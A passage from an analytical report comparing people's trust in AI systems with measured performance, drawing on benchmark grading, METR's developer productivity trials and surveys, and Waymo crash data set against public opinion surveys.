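All of these forecasts assume that each attempt was correctly graded as a success or failure. Grading is simple for a sum but can go wrong on other tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two language models graded the answers, and a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct. Coding benchmarks use automatic tests, which sometimes pass incomplete work.

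*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which measures how often human evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in results that Anthropic published in November 2026.

One could argue that this makes measured performance just another kind of trust report. If a success is whatever an evaluator approves of, a prescriptive model built on these results would predict human opinion, and the two kinds of model would no longer be distinct.

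However, checking finished work is different from guessing how it will turn out. A client asked whether an agent could design a floor plan has only the agent's reputation and perhaps a few earlier examples to go on. An evaluator can measure the rooms in the finished plan and compare it with a professional's version. If the agent has left out a staircase, the evaluator can see that, however much they trusted the agent before. Several evaluators can also check the same plan independently, and their disagreements give some idea of how often they make mistakes.

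Evaluators sometimes approve inadequate work, just as people in Zhou's 2024 study accepted plausible wrong answers. Such mistakes can inflate a high score more than a low one. When the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, evaluators could have wrongly approved at most 2.5 per cent of its projects. If they wrongly approved one in ten inadequate projects and rejected no good ones, a score of 41.3 per cent would mean a true rate of about 35 per cent. As agents improve, forecasts based on these scores depend more on how carefully people check the work.

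## Evidence from systems in everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks, and participants lost little by misjudging the system. In everyday use, the tasks and consequences are real, but nobody controls how difficult the tasks are, and researchers rarely have both a person's estimate and a measured result for the same work. A randomised trial with software developers collected both. For driverless cars, data on public opinion come from surveys and data on performance from crash reports, but few of the people surveyed have ridden in one.

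### How much time developers thought AI saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on large public software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. When they used AI, it was mostly through the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. At the end of the trial, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

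| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly longer to begin with. Becker and colleagues corrected the figure to 19 per cent, using the developers' forecasts as a measure of difficulty.

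The developers were wrong about whether AI would save time, but their forecasts helped distinguish long tasks from short ones. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

Experience hardly corrected the developers' estimates, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would take both with and without AI. In Yu and colleagues' factory task, by contrast, the screen showed the right answer after every glass. The developers must have shared a bias towards optimism, because their average estimate was 39 percentage points too favourable. Small samples would not explain this. Each developer completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths, and a rough calculation from the trial's confidence interval suggests that one developer's results would be compatible with anything from a third less time to twice as much. But errors from such small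 samples would go in both directions and mostly cancel out across 16 people.

One possible source of the bias is the time spent on suggestions that come to nothing. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the suggestions they got from Cursor. Suppose a piece of code takes *h* minutes to write by hand, trying the AI first takes *c* minutes, and the result is usable with probability *p*. Then

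expected time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*,

and AI saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. If *h* is 30, *c* is 15 and *p* is 0.44, the work takes 31.8 minutes on average, slightly longer than by hand. A developer could know the AI's success rate exactly and still expect it to save time, simply by forgetting the minutes spent on prompting and checking.

The formula also fits the finding that AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of task. People write familiar code faster, so *h* is smaller. If *h* falls to 20 minutes, the AI has to succeed 75 per cent of the time to break even. Becker and colleagues call their evidence on familiarity moderate, because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

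The trial therefore measured people working with AI rather than the AI alone. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working unaided, could often write the core code for such tasks but left out documentation or tests. A benchmark that checked only the core code would have counted these attempts as successes, although a developer would still have had to add the missing parts.

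Continued use does not show that people save time. After the trial, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have had good reason to rely on it even if it made them slower.

These results come from experts using 2025 tools on code they knew well. METR suspected that its finding that AI slows developers down might not hold more widely. It considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion.

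### Why newer estimates are hard to read

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

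The main problem is that people's trust in AI affected which results METR could collect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time needed by 5 per cent on 70 of them and by 50 per cent on the other 30. The true saving across all the tasks is 18.5 per cent, but if the developer submits only the 70 to a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5 per cent.

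METR therefore regards its estimates as probably too low. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial is a reason to be cautious about such judgements. Still, one developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Even if both figures were far off, the developer could still be right that AI was faster.

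Among the tasks they did submit, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. If developers abandoned the longest of these tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

Self-reports avoid these difficulties but have no measured result to check them against. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they gave lower estimates of how much more valuable it made their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI for jobs that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard, and these add more to speed than to value.

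The 2025 trial cannot be used to correct the survey's estimate. Developers in the trial believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, an error by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speed-up by that factor gives a twofold one. The same error can also be expressed as 39 percentage points of the time taken without AI. A threefold speed-up implies a 67 per cent saving, and subtracting 39 points from that gives a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Neither study gives a reason to prefer one correction over the other, and workers using newer tools on other tasks may make quite different errors. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

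Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of task selection. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, participants had less reason to refuse to take part, but the result doesn't measure how much faster either model makes people than working without AI. A result from one task is also weak evidence about other tasks.

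### Public trust in driverless cars

Los Angeles has both a recent survey on driverless cars and crash data covering a long period. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 9 per cent considered driverless cars such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Five per cent had used a driverless ride service in the previous year.

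National surveys also show low trust. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 per cent of US drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in 2025 that they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent the year before. Six in ten were afraid to ride in one. eDriving adds that 53 per cent would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the cars' rate of crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault, with the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

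| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

The 82 per cent figure depends on where the cars drove. Human crash rates vary much more between these cities than Waymo's do, so if Waymo had driven more of its miles in Phoenix and fewer in San Francisco, its average advantage would have been smaller even if its cars drove equally well. The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

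Waymo has an interest in these results, but it bases them on crash reports that US regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo raises the human crash rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent overall, and from 65 to about 49 per cent in Los Angeles. The benchmark also accounts for where in a city the cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. An error in the benchmark could change the size of the advantage, but it would have to be very large to remove it.

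The survey's 9 per cent is a share of people, not an estimate of risk, so it cannot be subtracted from any of these figures. Residents may also have set a high standard for "safe", since only 17 per cent of them considered rides with Uber or Lyft drivers safe from harassment or crime. Judged by their ranking of forms of transport, which is more informative than the percentage, residents under-trust driverless cars. They ranked the cars below every other form of transport for crash safety, including cars with human drivers, although Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same city.

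Most of them had never ridden in one, however, so their answers, unlike the ratings to which researchers fit descriptive models, were not reactions to a record they had watched. The survey also could not separate distrust of Waymo's technology from distrust of how other drivers would react to it. Attitudes may not be about driving at all. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that 73 per cent of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, and *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that their greatest fear is job losses. Someone who fears job losses could still estimate the crash rate correctly.

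### When the situation is unusual

An average crash rate may be a poor predictor of safety in unusual situations. For example, Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison does not show whether its cars are safer than human drivers there.

Crash records also leave out near misses. If a driverless car enters a stretch of road closed for construction and gets out without hitting anything, the number of injury crashes stays the same. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record while its cars repeatedly do something that could cause a serious crash.

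Even crashes would be hard to learn from in such rare conditions. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about 27,000 such miles. Human drivers, at their average rate, would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had ten times that rate in closures, they would have about one injury crash there on average, and the chance of having none would be more than a third. One extra crash among roughly 180 would not noticeably change the overall rate. A passenger who sees traffic cones across the road ahead therefore has good reason to trust the car less than its overall record would support.
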